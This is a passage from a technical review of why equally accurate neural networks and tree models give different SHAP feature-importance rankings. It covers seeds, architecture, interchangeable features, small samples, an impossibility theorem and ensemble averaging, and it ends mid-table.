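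| Dataset | Branches | All | Top 75% | Top 50% | Top 25% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 | averaged | 1.00 | 0.92* | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| H1N1 | end to end | 1.00 | 0.97* | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98* |
| H7N9 | averaged | 0.70 | 0.69* | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73* |
| H7N9 | end to end | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68* | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Claborne and colleagues conclude that the selected molecules predict consistently well even though the rankings vary. The H1N1 figures are weak evidence for this because the task is so easy. The test set also had only 15 or 18 samples (the paper describes the split in two different ways). With nine infected and nine uninfected samples, one wrongly ordered pair lowers the AUC by about 0.01, so most of the differences in the H1N1 rows amount to one or two pairs. The lowest value, 0.92, came from removing only the lowest-ranked quarter of the molecules, while removing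 90% of them did no harm, which would be strange if the ranking measured usefulness well.

A network that classifies all 15 test samples correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Two networks with perfect scores may therefore differ considerably in accuracy, which may explain part of the difference in their rankings. The samples may also be less independent than their number suggests, because five come from each condition at each time point. Unless the split kept each group of five together, most test samples had closely related samples in the training data.

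The tests also lack a comparison with randomly chosen molecules. The top 10% of the H1N1 list still contains about 250 molecules, and infection probably changes many of the molecules outside it too. If 250 random molecules also gave an AUC near 1, the result would not be evidence that SHAP had ranked the molecules well.

The H7N9 task is harder, so it is more informative. With averaged branches, the top 10% of molecules gave a slightly higher AUC than the full set, 0.73 against 0.70. With branches joined end to end, the top 10% gave the same average as the full set, but with a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.03 for averaged branches. Averaging might therefore select more dependable molecules. But the two sets of networks also differed in their layer sizes, because end-to-end joining gave larger branches to the data types with more inputs.

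Claborne and colleagues clustered the samples by their SHAP values and checked whether the clusters matched the true classes. The match was poor throughout. On a scale from 0 to 1, it never averaged above 0.1, and a second measure, which corrects for chance, never averaged above 0. Because performance started at chance level, it could not drop further when they used fewer molecules. The lack of a significant drop, which they note, therefore doesn't show that the shorter lists preserve information.

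### Whether runs agree on biology

Two networks might give high ranks to different proteins that are involved in the same biological process. To check this, Claborne and colleagues linked the molecules from each H1N1 run to Gene Ontology terms, which are standard labels for the functions of genes and their products. They then tested which terms were over-represented among the highly ranked molecules, a method called enrichment analysis. This analysis is new in the published version. The ten leading terms tended to differ between runs, and they take this as support for the view that the instability extends to biological function.

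The disagreement is evidence against the most reassuring explanation, that the networks merely swap interchangeable genes from the same pathways. But enrichment analysis starts from the SHAP ranking, so an unstable ranking can make the list of terms unstable even if the networks rely on much the same biology. Keeping only the top ten terms makes this worse. If 30 terms were equally enriched and small random differences decided which ten came first, two runs would share only about three of their ten terms on average. Many Gene Ontology terms also overlap, so two runs may list different terms for nearly the same set of genes.

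A more informative check would correlate the enrichment scores of all terms across runs, after merging terms that share most of their genes. Repeating the analysis on shuffled rankings would show how much agreement arises by chance. If the original scores agreed about as little as the shuffled ones, the claim that the runs differ in their biology would be much stronger, though it would still rest on a single dataset of 60 samples.

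### Networks for credit and share prices

An earlier finance study allows a rough comparison between the effects of seed and layer size. In *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a Bank of England staff working paper, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) predicted whether 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan would default. They used 144 networks, one for each combination of four seeds, three hidden-layer sizes (4, 10 and 20 units), three learning rates, two training lengths and two optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights). In a second experiment, they predicted daily share returns with two kinds of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU, and tested the networks on periods before and during the 2007–08 financial crisis.

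The similarity score for each pair of networks was the average absolute difference between their SHAP values, rescaled so that the most similar pair scored 100 and the least similar 0. A regression then estimated, for each setting, how much the score falls when two networks differ in it.

| Task and network | Different seed | Different hidden-layer size |
|---|---|---|
| Credit default, feed-forward | −3.9 | −3.7 |
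| Share returns before the crisis, LSTM | −6.4 | −3.8 |
| Share returns before the crisis, GRU | −8.0 | −3.7 |
| Share returns during the crisis, LSTM | −6.4 | −3.7 |
| Share returns during the crisis, GRU | −7.4 | −3.2 |

In every row, changing the layer size moved the SHAP values no more than changing the seed did. The layer-size figures may overstate the effect of architecture, because resizing a layer also changes its initial weights. There is little sign in these data that hidden-layer size had any effect beyond that of the new weights, at least within the narrow range of 4 to 20 units.

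The optimiser seems to have mattered more in one case, the LSTM before the crisis. The regression has a separate term for each of the two optimisers, with identical coefficients, presumably because two networks that differ on one must also differ on the other. If so, the two coefficients have to be added, which gives −14.6, more than twice the effect of the seed. If an architecture comparison lets the optimiser vary, a difference caused by the optimiser could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the layers.

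Kumar and colleagues mainly conclude that the networks made similar predictions but had different explanations. On the credit data, the baseline similarity was 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for SHAP values. These numbers are not directly comparable, because each scale runs from its own least similar pair to its own most similar pair. A single network with unusual predictions would stretch the prediction scale and make all the other pairs look alike.

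Kumar and colleagues also counted which feature came first in the more accurate networks. The customer's most recent repayment status ranked first in 34% of them and last in another 34%. This would be very surprising if they ranked features by absolute SHAP values. It would be less surprising if they used signed averages, because a strong feature can then land at either end of the list. The customer's sex came first in 9% of networks according to one passage of the paper and 12% according to another. They warn that a lender could exploit such variation by choosing a model whose explanation looks acceptable.

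The accuracy threshold for this count was 78%. But 77.9% of the customers did not default, so a model that predicted "no default" for everyone would be 77.9% accurate. Some of the qualifying networks may therefore have learned very little, in which case their feature rankings would be largely arbitrary. Matching networks by accuracy is useful only if they clearly beat a trivial model.

Logistic regression had similar accuracy on the credit data, and its coefficients barely changed across fitting algorithms and penalties. Linear regression was similarly steady on the share data. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend simpler models for high-stakes decisions. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it sets regression coefficients against SHAP values, and a regression has no hidden layers to resize. Simple models also aren't always steady when features are numerous and correlated. Bensmail's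 gene rankings, for example, changed with the strength of the penalty.

### Other comparisons on the same data

Very few studies compare SHAP rankings from several deep architectures on the same data, and it is hard to find one that also repeats runs, uses the same explainer for every model and matches the models' accuracy. Studies of random seeds seldom provide this comparison. Müller and colleagues used one architecture per dataset and varied only the initial weights. Apicella and colleagues also used one architecture per dataset.

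Uddin and Aziz compared an LSTM, a transformer and a set of boosted trees on 590,540 card transactions. The correlation between the SHAP rankings of the LSTM and the transformer was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.26. Architecture may not account for all of this disagreement, because each network had its own explainer and the comparison included no retrained copies to show the effect of the seed. The correlation also covered only features that at least one model ranked in its top 30. Many of these rank high for one model and low for another, which lowers the correlation.

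The individual rankings were already noisy. Uddin and Aziz recalculated the LSTM's ranking on 30 random samples of 200 test transactions, and the agreement they report corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.48. Researchers who find agreement this low for one network should compute SHAP values for more transactions before comparing architectures.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer*, tested 20 methods, including three deep networks that rank genes by SHAP. In 90 survival experiments, DeePathNet placed at least one clinically established biomarker in its top ten 44 times, Pathformer 21 times and CustOmics 7 times. DeePathNet and Pathformer are both transformers that use known biological pathways, so knowing a network's broad architecture does little to predict which genes it will rank highly.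 The methods also differ in many ways besides architecture, and Li and colleagues measured stability across subsets of the data, not across seeds.

*Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* applies DeepSHAP to an MLP and a convolutional network trained to predict the activity of a bacterial DNA switch, using the same three background datasets for both. However, the MLP also receives 256 features that describe short DNA sequences regardless of position, and these can receive attribution that would otherwise go to individual positions. Rankings are easiest to compare when every architecture has the same inputs.

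An architecture that looks stable under another attribution method may not be stable under SHAP. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compared three convolutional networks on medical images using two gradient-based methods, and the networks' order by stability differed between the two methods.

The best hint that architecture affects SHAP rankings, beyond the effect of the random seed, comes from a master's thesis on film reviews, *Impacts of Model Choice in XAI* (Alexander, 2023). Alexander trained 400 convolutional networks, 400 LSTMs and 400 transformers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and kept the 40 most accurate of each type. The networks varied in layer size and other settings, and each included a component that selects the words used for the prediction. Alexander then retrained every network with the same settings but without the training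 terms that guide this selection.

The convolutional networks were almost equally accurate with and without these terms (77.2% and 77.0%), but without them SHAP agreed slightly better with passages that people had marked as important (0.140 instead of 0.131, on a scale from 0 to 1). LSTMs and transformers showed no significant difference. Alexander concludes that SHAP can favour certain model structures, although only the training objective changed, not the layers.

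Alexander also found that, on average, a network's SHAP ranking was closer to that of its retrained counterpart than to 76% of the other rankings for convolutional networks, 79% for LSTMs and 85% for transformers. If the settings made no difference, these figures would be about 50%. So networks with the same settings seem to produce more similar rankings than networks with different settings, assuming retraining started from new weights. The settings also included how many words of each review the network could process and how it represented them, so layer sizes may account for only part of the similarity.

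## Finding out why equally accurate networks disagree

Equally accurate networks can rank the same proteins differently for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. Collecting more samples helps if the networks are fitting noise, but not if two proteins always rise and fall together. The analyst can recognise signs of most causes in networks they have already trained.

### Interchangeable features and starting weights

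Suppose two features are exact copies, $x_1 = x_2 = x$, and the target is $x$ itself. The model is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a network with no hidden layer, and any two weights that sum to 1 predict perfectly. Write $m$ for the average of $x^2$. Half the mean squared error is then

$$L = \frac{m}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = m(w_1 + w_2 - 1).$$

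The two weights have equal gradients, so each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both, and $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its initial value. If the weights start at 0.04 and 0.01, training has to raise their sum from 0.05 to 1, so it adds 0.475 to each and they end at 0.515 and 0.485.

The SHAP value of each feature is its weight times the distance of $x$ from the background average, so $x_1$ ranks first. Half of all seeds will produce the two starting weights in the opposite order and put $x_2$ first. Batch order has no effect here, because the two features are identical in every batch. This fits the finding of Apicella and colleagues that initial weights changed attributions on tabular data more than batch order did, although their networks were far more complicated.

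*Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026) applies DeepExplainer to networks that classify quantum entanglement. It suggests that such differences arise because different starting weights lead to distinct local minima, or separate low points of the error, which use the inputs in slightly different ways. This explanation is common, but the differences can also arise without separate minima. In the example, all the perfect solutions lie on one unbroken line, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and the seed determines where on the line training stops.

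*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey of which solution training reaches when many fit equally well, explains that training a linear regression ends at the best-fitting solution closest to the starting weights. Larger starting weights can therefore produce larger gaps. For example, training that starts at (0.4, −0.3) ends at (0.85, 0.15).

The analyst can recognise interchangeable features by adding their SHAP values for each patient and comparing the sums across networks. In the example, the sum is the same in every network while the separate values change. If the features are imperfect copies, the sum should still vary much less than the separate values. The analyst has to add the values before taking absolute values, because a network with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 makes the same predictions as the others, but its absolute SHAP values add up to twice as much.

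Caraker and colleagues point out that SHAP's accounting rule doesn't force the values within a group of features to offset each other across models, because the group's total can also change. If the values do offset each other, that is evidence that the models are substituting one feature for another. A second check is to retrain without one of two suspected substitutes, then without both. Accuracy should hold in the first case and fall in the second, unless other features carry the same information.

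### How the architecture changes the split

Now write each weight as a square, $w_j = u_j^2$, and train $u_1$ and $u_2$ instead. This describes a small two-layer network in which each input has its own hidden unit, with the same weight on the way in and on the way out. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = 2m(w_1 + w_2 - 1)\,u_j.$$

Each step now multiplies $u_1$ and $u_2$ by the same factor, so the ratio $w_1/w_2$ stays constant rather than the difference $w_1 - w_2$. The earlier starting weights, 0.04 and 0.01, have a ratio of four to one, so training ends at 0.8 and 0.2. Both architectures start from the same function and end with perfect predictions, but $x_1$ is now four times as important as $x_2$ instead of 6% more important.

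A third version also reverses the ranking. Each hidden unit has separate incoming and outgoing weights, so that $w_j = a_jb_j$. The gradient for $a_j$ is proportional to $b_j$, and the gradient for $b_j$ is proportional to $a_j$, so with very small steps $a_j^2$ and $b_j^2$ change at the same rate and their difference stays constant. $w_1$ starts as 0.2 × 0.2 and $w_2$ as 1 × 0.01.

| Form of each weight | Starting $w_1$, $w_2$ | What stays constant | Final $w_1$, $w_2$ |
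|---|---|---|---|
| $w_j$ | 0.04, 0.01 | $w_1 - w_2$ | 0.515, 0.485 |
| $u_j^2$ | 0.04, 0.01 | $w_1/w_2$ | 0.80, 0.20 |
| $a_jb_j$ | 0.04, 0.01 | $a_j^2 - b_j^2$ for each feature | 0.14, 0.86 |

The second feature overtakes the first because its large incoming weight makes its outgoing weight grow quickly. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that the solution for networks of this kind depends on both the overall scale of the starting weights and their "shape", meaning their relative sizes in the two layers.

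*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) uses the term "conservation law" for a quantity that training leaves at its starting value. Real training generally preserves such quantities only approximately, because it takes finite steps and uses random batches. The first two rows of the table are exceptions, because identical features receive identical updates whatever the batch. The laws that hold depend on the network, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) calls finding all of them for a given architecture and loss a fundamental question. An analyst therefore usually can't tell from a network's design how it will divide credit.

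The scale of the starting weights can matter even when neither feature starts with a larger weight. Suppose $x_2 = 0.9x_1$ and the target is $x_1$. For a version of the squared network extended to allow negative weights, the 2022 survey gives two limits. Very small starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, here (1, 0). Very large ones lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, here about (0.55, 0.50). The share of the prediction credited to $x_1$ is therefore 100% in the first case and 55% in the second.

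*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the first limit to deeper networks of this type, with a modified sum of absolute weights. Common initialisation schemes draw smaller weights for wider layers, so resizing a layer may also change their scale.

All these networks compute linear functions. According to the 2022 survey, understanding of nonlinear networks in regression is very limited, even for extremely simple models. The derivations prove that the seed and the architecture can determine a ranking without affecting accuracy, but they don't estimate how often this happens in large networks trained on proteins.

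### What weight decay changes

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights. In the first version of the example, adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the error makes each weight also shrink in proportion to its own size. The shared part of the two gradients still cancels in the difference, which leaves

$$\frac{d(w_1 - w_2)}{dt} = -\lambda(w_1 - w_2), \qquad w_1 - w_2 = \bigl(w_1(0) - w_2(0)\bigr)e^{-\lambda t}.$$

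Here $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. With enough training the weights become equal and the features tie, whatever the seed.

That can take far longer than a normal training run. Apicella and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.0001$. Their spoken-letter networks with the smallest batches trained for about 17,600 steps at an effective learning rate of about 0.01, which gives $\lambda t = 0.018$. In the linear example, the difference would shrink by less than 2% with those settings.

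Their image networks used a learning rate 100 times as high and took more steps. If that rate stayed constant, then by the same formula, training with the smallest batches would remove almost the entire difference. This could be one reason initial weights mattered less on images, but it is only a guess, because a 20-layer image network behaves very differently from the example.

Weight decay doesn't even out the importances of interchangeable features in every architecture. In the squared network, a penalty on $u_1$ and $u_2$ again multiplies both by the same factor at each step, so the ratio stays at four to one. An analyst who suspects that two features are interchangeable can retrain with several strengths of weight decay and check whether their importances converge. If the importances don't converge, the features may still be interchangeable.

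### Predictions on rows that never occur

SHAP's hybrid rows can contain combinations of values that never occur in the data. This can happen, for example, when we compare the earlier model $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$ with $g = x_1 + 2x_2$ on data that contain only the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Row | $f$ | $g$ | Occurs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | no |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | no |
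| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | yes |

With (0, 0) as the background, the SHAP values at (1, 1) are 2.5 and 0.5 under $f$, as before, but 1 and 2 under $g$. The ranking reverses because $f$ and $g$ differ on two rows where nobody can measure accuracy.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an image classifier that tends to answer "dog" when many random pixels are black. SHAP blacks out pixels to represent absent features, so its explanation of a real dog photograph would partly reflect this quirk. The paper also describes how Slack and colleagues manipulated SHAP explanations by training a model that differed from the original only on inputs unlike the data. They did this deliberately, so their result shows how much explanations can change, but not how much they usually change when someone retrains a network.

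Exact copies are a special case, because the hybrid rows give $x_1$ and $x_2$ different values. A table of correlations can miss other cases. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let $x_3 = x_1x_2$. No two of these features are correlated, but the models $f = x_3$ and $g = x_1x_2$ agree on every possible row of real data. With the four possible rows as background, the global importances of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0, 0 and 1 under $f$, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 under $g$.

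The analyst can detect this cause without retraining the networks, by comparing their predictions on held-out patients and on the hybrid rows that SHAP creates. If the networks agree closely on the patients but not on the hybrids, their behaviour away from the data contributes to the difference in ranking. In the table above, the two models' predictions are identical on the real rows and differ by 1 or 2 on the hybrids.

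Observational SHAP values offer another check because they average only over plausible rows. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common, both features get 0.75 under both models. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues that explanations based on unrealistic rows are often incorrect. Interventional values still correctly describe how one model responds to any input, however. If estimation noise is small, a difference that disappears under observational values therefore suggests that the models differ in behaviour the data did not constrain.

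### Near-ties in importance

Two features can also swap ranks when neither can replace the other. Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2$, where the two features are independent and vary equally. One network might learn weights of 1.01 and 0.99, and another 0.99 and 1.01. Both give accurate importances, but their opposite rankings have no scientific meaning because the true importances are equal.

A near-tie between two features is easy to recognise. Each feature's importance hardly changes from network to network, and the gap between them is smaller than that slight variation. Removing either feature reduces accuracy. If the features are interchangeable instead, one can have most of the pair's importance in some networks and little in others.

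Caraker and colleagues tested their normal formula for reversals on 1,325 pairs of correlated features in boosted trees, across six datasets.

| Average gap, in standard deviations | Pairs | Predicted reversals | Observed reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.5 | 674 | 40% | 18% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 23% | 23% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 13% | 15% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
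| over 3 | 113 | 0% | 0% |

Reversals become rare once the gap is about twice its standard deviation. Any gap that roughly follows a normal distribution would produce the close match in most rows, so we can infer little about causes from it. The mismatch in the first row may come from unimportant features that the trees never use. Two such features both have an importance of exactly zero, so they tie instead of reversing. Networks rarely give exact zeros, so their near-ties may reverse more often than those of trees.

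### Small samples with many features

The identical-feature example also shows what happens when samples are scarce. For a linear model, each gradient descent step adds a combination of training rows to the weights. If all the rows point in one direction, as when $x_1 = x_2$, training changes the weights only in that direction.

The H1N1 influenza dataset had 2,507 molecules and 60 samples, about 45 of which were used for training. Training a linear model on those samples could change its weights in at most 45 directions. In the other 2,462 directions, or 98% of the total, the weights would keep their random initial values. These initial values cancel out in the predictions for the training samples, but they still affect the ranking because SHAP scores each molecule separately.

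The same holds for the first layer of any fully connected network under plain gradient descent, because the gradient for each unit's incoming weights is also a combination of training rows. Claborne and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, so the count doesn't apply exactly to their networks. The count still shows why starting weights can have a large effect when features greatly outnumber samples.

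Claborne and colleagues offer a different explanation for why noise columns damaged their rankings. They speculate that a deep network can find almost any combination of features that reduces the training error, so more noise columns give it more chances to rely on noise by mistake. This is plausible with only 45 samples, where the strongest chance correlation with the outcome is typically about 0.40 among 100 noise columns and about 0.53 among 4,000.

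However, a chance correlation is the same for every network trained on the same data, so by itself it would lead them all to the same wrong ranking. It can explain differences between seeds only if several misleading combinations work about equally well and the starting weights determine which one a network uses. The influenza experiments did not test this.

Other studies support a role for sample size and noise. Apicella and colleagues cite Poiret and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations from near-optimal models tended to become more stable as the training data grew, and Semenova and colleagues (2023), who showed that noisier data tend to enlarge the set of near-optimal models.

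An analyst can test whether the networks disagree because there are too few samples by training several networks on half, three quarters and all of the training samples, using the same samples for every seed at each size. If agreement between seeds rises steeply with sample size, more samples will probably help. If it stays flat, interchangeable features are a more likely cause, since extra samples don't make exact copies distinguishable. The analyst can also add a shuffled copy of each feature. If a real protein often ranks below shuffled ones, its rank isn't worth interpreting.

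### Noisy gradients

Some versions of SHAP use the slope of the network's output, and two networks with nearly identical predictions can have very different slopes. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a model changes its predictions by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. Such differences could contribute to the variation in image gradients that Woerl and colleagues measured.

In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained ten networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people, changing the seed that shuffled the participants during training. Their explanation methods included Gradient SHAP, which multiplies slopes by the distance between the explained row and a background row, and SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting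 attributions. Using SmoothGrad provides a test of whether local roughness in the slopes causes most of the disagreement between networks, because if it does, the averaging should remove much of that disagreement.

Smoothing removed very little of the variation between networks. For each variant, Reynolds and Pan divided the standard deviation of its importance across the ten networks by its mean. With smoothing, the median of this ratio fell from 0.45 to 0.43 for Gradient SHAP and from 0.46 to 0.43 for DeepLIFT, but rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for plain gradients. Most of the variation in these networks therefore seems to have another source, although a different noise level might have removed more of it.

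The number of layers made a larger difference. Without smoothing, the median variation for Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients was 0.33 to 0.34 in networks with two hidden layers, about 0.45 with three, and 0.42 to 0.44 with four. Reynolds and Pan conclude that stability depends mainly on the attribution method and not the architecture, but the two-layer networks varied about a quarter less than the three-layer ones. Only five networks had two layers and only five had four, so this difference needs confirming.

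The KernelSHAP check for DeepSHAP's approximation error can also test whether noisy gradients cause the disagreement, because KernelSHAP doesn't use gradients. If the networks disagree only under Gradient SHAP, noisy gradients are probably the cause.

### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Whatever the cause, the result is a set of good models that put some pair of features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues prove that no single ranking can then have three properties:

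- **Faithful:** if feature $j$ is more important than feature $k$ in a model, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

**Theorem.** If a set of models contains $f$ and $f'$ such that $I_j(f) > I_k(f)$ and $I_k(f') > I_j(f')$, then no ranking is stable, complete and faithful to every model in the set.

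**Proof.** A complete ranking has to put one of the two features above the other. Suppose it puts $j$ above $k$. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But $k$ is more important in $f'$, so the ranking isn't faithful to $f'$. If the ranking puts $k$ above $j$ instead, it isn't faithful to $f$, for the same reason. ∎

The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem. Under Caraker and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, the first two properties already conflict, because a ranking faithful to both models would have to put $j$ above $k$ and $k$ above $j$. Completeness matters under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking may leave features tied but must never contradict a model. The same proof works for that definition, but a ranking can then avoid the conflict by leaving $j$ and $k$ tied.

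### How much rests on the premise

The proof uses no property of SHAP and doesn't mention correlation or accuracy. It depends entirely on the premise that good models rank the two features in opposite orders.

Caraker and colleagues support the premise with an argument from symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, any model that gives them unequal importance can have its inputs swapped without changing its error. For example, $0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2$ becomes $0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$, which ranks the two features in the opposite order. A fully connected network allows this swap because exchanging the two features' first-layer weights produces the second model. A network with separate branches for proteins and metabolites generally allows it only between features in the same branch.

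They then argue that random training will produce each order half the time. This requires that training almost never gives the two features exactly equal importance, and they acknowledge that their argument for this step is informal.

Real features are seldom perfectly symmetric, so it matters how much accuracy a model loses by changing their order. Suppose the true relation is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with positive weights, and the features have variance 1 and correlation $r$. The smallest change that makes them tie is to replace both weights with their average. This raises the mean squared error by

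$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{w_1 - w_2}{2}(x_1 - x_2)\right)^2\right] = \frac{(w_1 - w_2)^2(1 - r)}{2}.$$

Any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above this amount admits models with both orders.

| True weights | Correlation | Extra error needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.0036 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.0324 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.0009 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0 | 0.0050 |

The order of two features can be reversed with little loss of accuracy if they are highly correlated or differ only slightly in importance. Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as one way to avoid the theorem, but the last row and the earlier example with $x_3 = x_1x_2$ both show that a near-tie can satisfy the premise without any correlation.

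Their experiments with boosted trees on the breast cancer data fit this account. Largest perimeter and largest area, which have a correlation of 0.98, have similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order flipped only 2% of the time. Both flip rates include the effect of changing the data split.

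Credit data show the same pattern. In a simulated dataset, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 but kept the same order in all 25 tree models, because one was clearly more important. In 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. The borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important.

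The premise also holds however rarely models rank two features in opposite orders, so it covers both the pair that flipped 2% of the time and the pair that flipped 48% of the time. No order of mean area and concave points is faithful to every model, but one order is right for about 98% of them or more, which may be good enough for choosing a protein to test.

Boosted trees can also favour one feature over others correlated with it, but through a different mechanism. They are built in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the feature chosen first keeps a slight advantage in later trees, so credit gradually concentrates on it. In their simulations, concentration increased with the number of trees in one model but stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees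 among independent models. A network adjusts all its weights together, so this mechanism doesn't carry over directly. The squared-weight example shows a comparable effect, since a feature's weight grows faster if it starts larger.

Tree models can avoid seed effects altogether. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models gave identical rankings. When they kept the seed fixed and trained on different samples of the rows, instability returned, with 45 unstable pairs. A ranking that is identical across seeds may therefore still change when models are trained on data from new patients.

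Their survey of 77 public datasets also used only boosted trees. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features exceeded the 10% threshold for instability. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. Part of this increase comes from counting a dataset if it has even one unstable pair, since datasets with more features contain more pairs. A pair with a true reversal rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of crossing the threshold when 20 models are used. With 50 such pairs, all independent, at least one would cross it 98% of the time.

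The survey shows that tree models commonly have at least one pair of features whose ranking is unstable, but it doesn't show that their top-ranked features are usually unstable. It gives no estimate for deep networks, so researchers who use them have to count ranking reversals in their own retrained models.

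## Combining networks to get a steadier ranking

An analyst can also use the networks trained to count ranking reversals to get a steadier ranking. Ensemble averaging ranks each feature by its average importance across several independently trained networks, so the variation caused by different seeds partly cancels.

1. Take the $M$ retrained networks whose error is within the tolerance, and explain them all with the same background dataset, rows and SHAP settings.
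2. Compute every feature's global importance in each network. If some networks have larger outputs than others, divide each network's importances by their total so that no network dominates.
3. Average each feature's importance over the networks and rank the features by the result.
4. Beside each average, report the standard deviation across networks and the number of networks that put the feature in the top $k$.

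This takes $M$ training runs and $M$ SHAP calculations, which is usually practical with DeepSHAP but may not be with KernelSHAP. Hwang and colleagues took about a day to explain one network on the credit dataset with KernelSHAP, so explaining 25 networks on the same processor would take about 25 days.

One faulty network can distort a feature's mean importance. The median is less affected, but Caraker and colleagues calculate that it needs about 57% more networks to match the mean's precision when importances follow a normal distribution. Dropping the most extreme 5% of values at each end before averaging needs less than 1% more networks.

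### How many networks the average needs

Let $D_i$ be the gap between two features' importances in network $i$. Over all networks that the procedure could produce, the gap has mean $\Delta > 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Independent seeds make the gaps independent for a given dataset, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Var}(D_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

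The averaged ranking reverses the two features when $\bar D$ is negative. If $\bar D$ is roughly normal, the chance of that is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right).$$

This equals 5% when $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma = 1.645$, which gives the formula in *The Attribution Impossibility*:

$$M = 1.645^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Suppose the gap in importance between two proteins has a standard deviation of 0.08 across networks. If their average importances are 0.30 and 0.20, the formula gives $2.71 \times 0.0064/0.01 = 1.7$, so two networks are enough. If the averages are 0.205 and 0.200, it gives 694, because the number of networks needed quadruples each time the gap halves.

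| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Chance that one network reverses the pair | Networks for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 11 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 44 |
| 0.15 | 44% | 121 |
| 0.05 | 48% | 1,084 |

The 5% applies to one pair of features and one average. Two laboratories that each averaged this many networks would still disagree about which feature in the pair ranks higher 9.5% of the time.

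For interchangeable features, $\Delta$ is zero, and adding more networks cannot settle their order. Caraker and colleagues prove that such features tie in a balanced ensemble, where each leads equally often. Random seeds seldom produce exact balance, so the averages usually differ slightly and software still prints one feature above the other. The analyst therefore has to decide what counts as a tie, for example by computing a confidence interval for the gap from how much it varies across the networks. If the interval includes zero, the data do not support ranking one feature above the other.

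Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ from a pilot of five models, but five are too few for close pairs. An average over five networks has a standard error of $0.45\sigma$, so if the true gap is $0.15\sigma$, the pilot would typically show a gap of about $0.38\sigma$, in either direction. The formula would then give 19 networks instead of 121. It is safer to add networks in batches and recompute the interval. Caraker and colleagues outline such a scheme, with 5, 10 and then 25 models, and estimate that it would need about 12 models per dataset on average. They acknowledge that repeated testing requires stricter cut-offs than the ones they use.

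### DASH and its tests on boosted trees

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker et al.) introduces DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). The method trains 200 boosted-tree models with randomly chosen settings that let each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features. It keeps the models that perform within a set tolerance of the best one, selects up to 30 of these that rely on the features as differently as possible, and averages their SHAP values.

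The standard workflow explains the best of 30 tuned models. Seed averaging combines 30 models with the same settings but different seeds. Each method's stability was measured as the mean Spearman correlation between the rankings from 50 runs.

| Data | Best single model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
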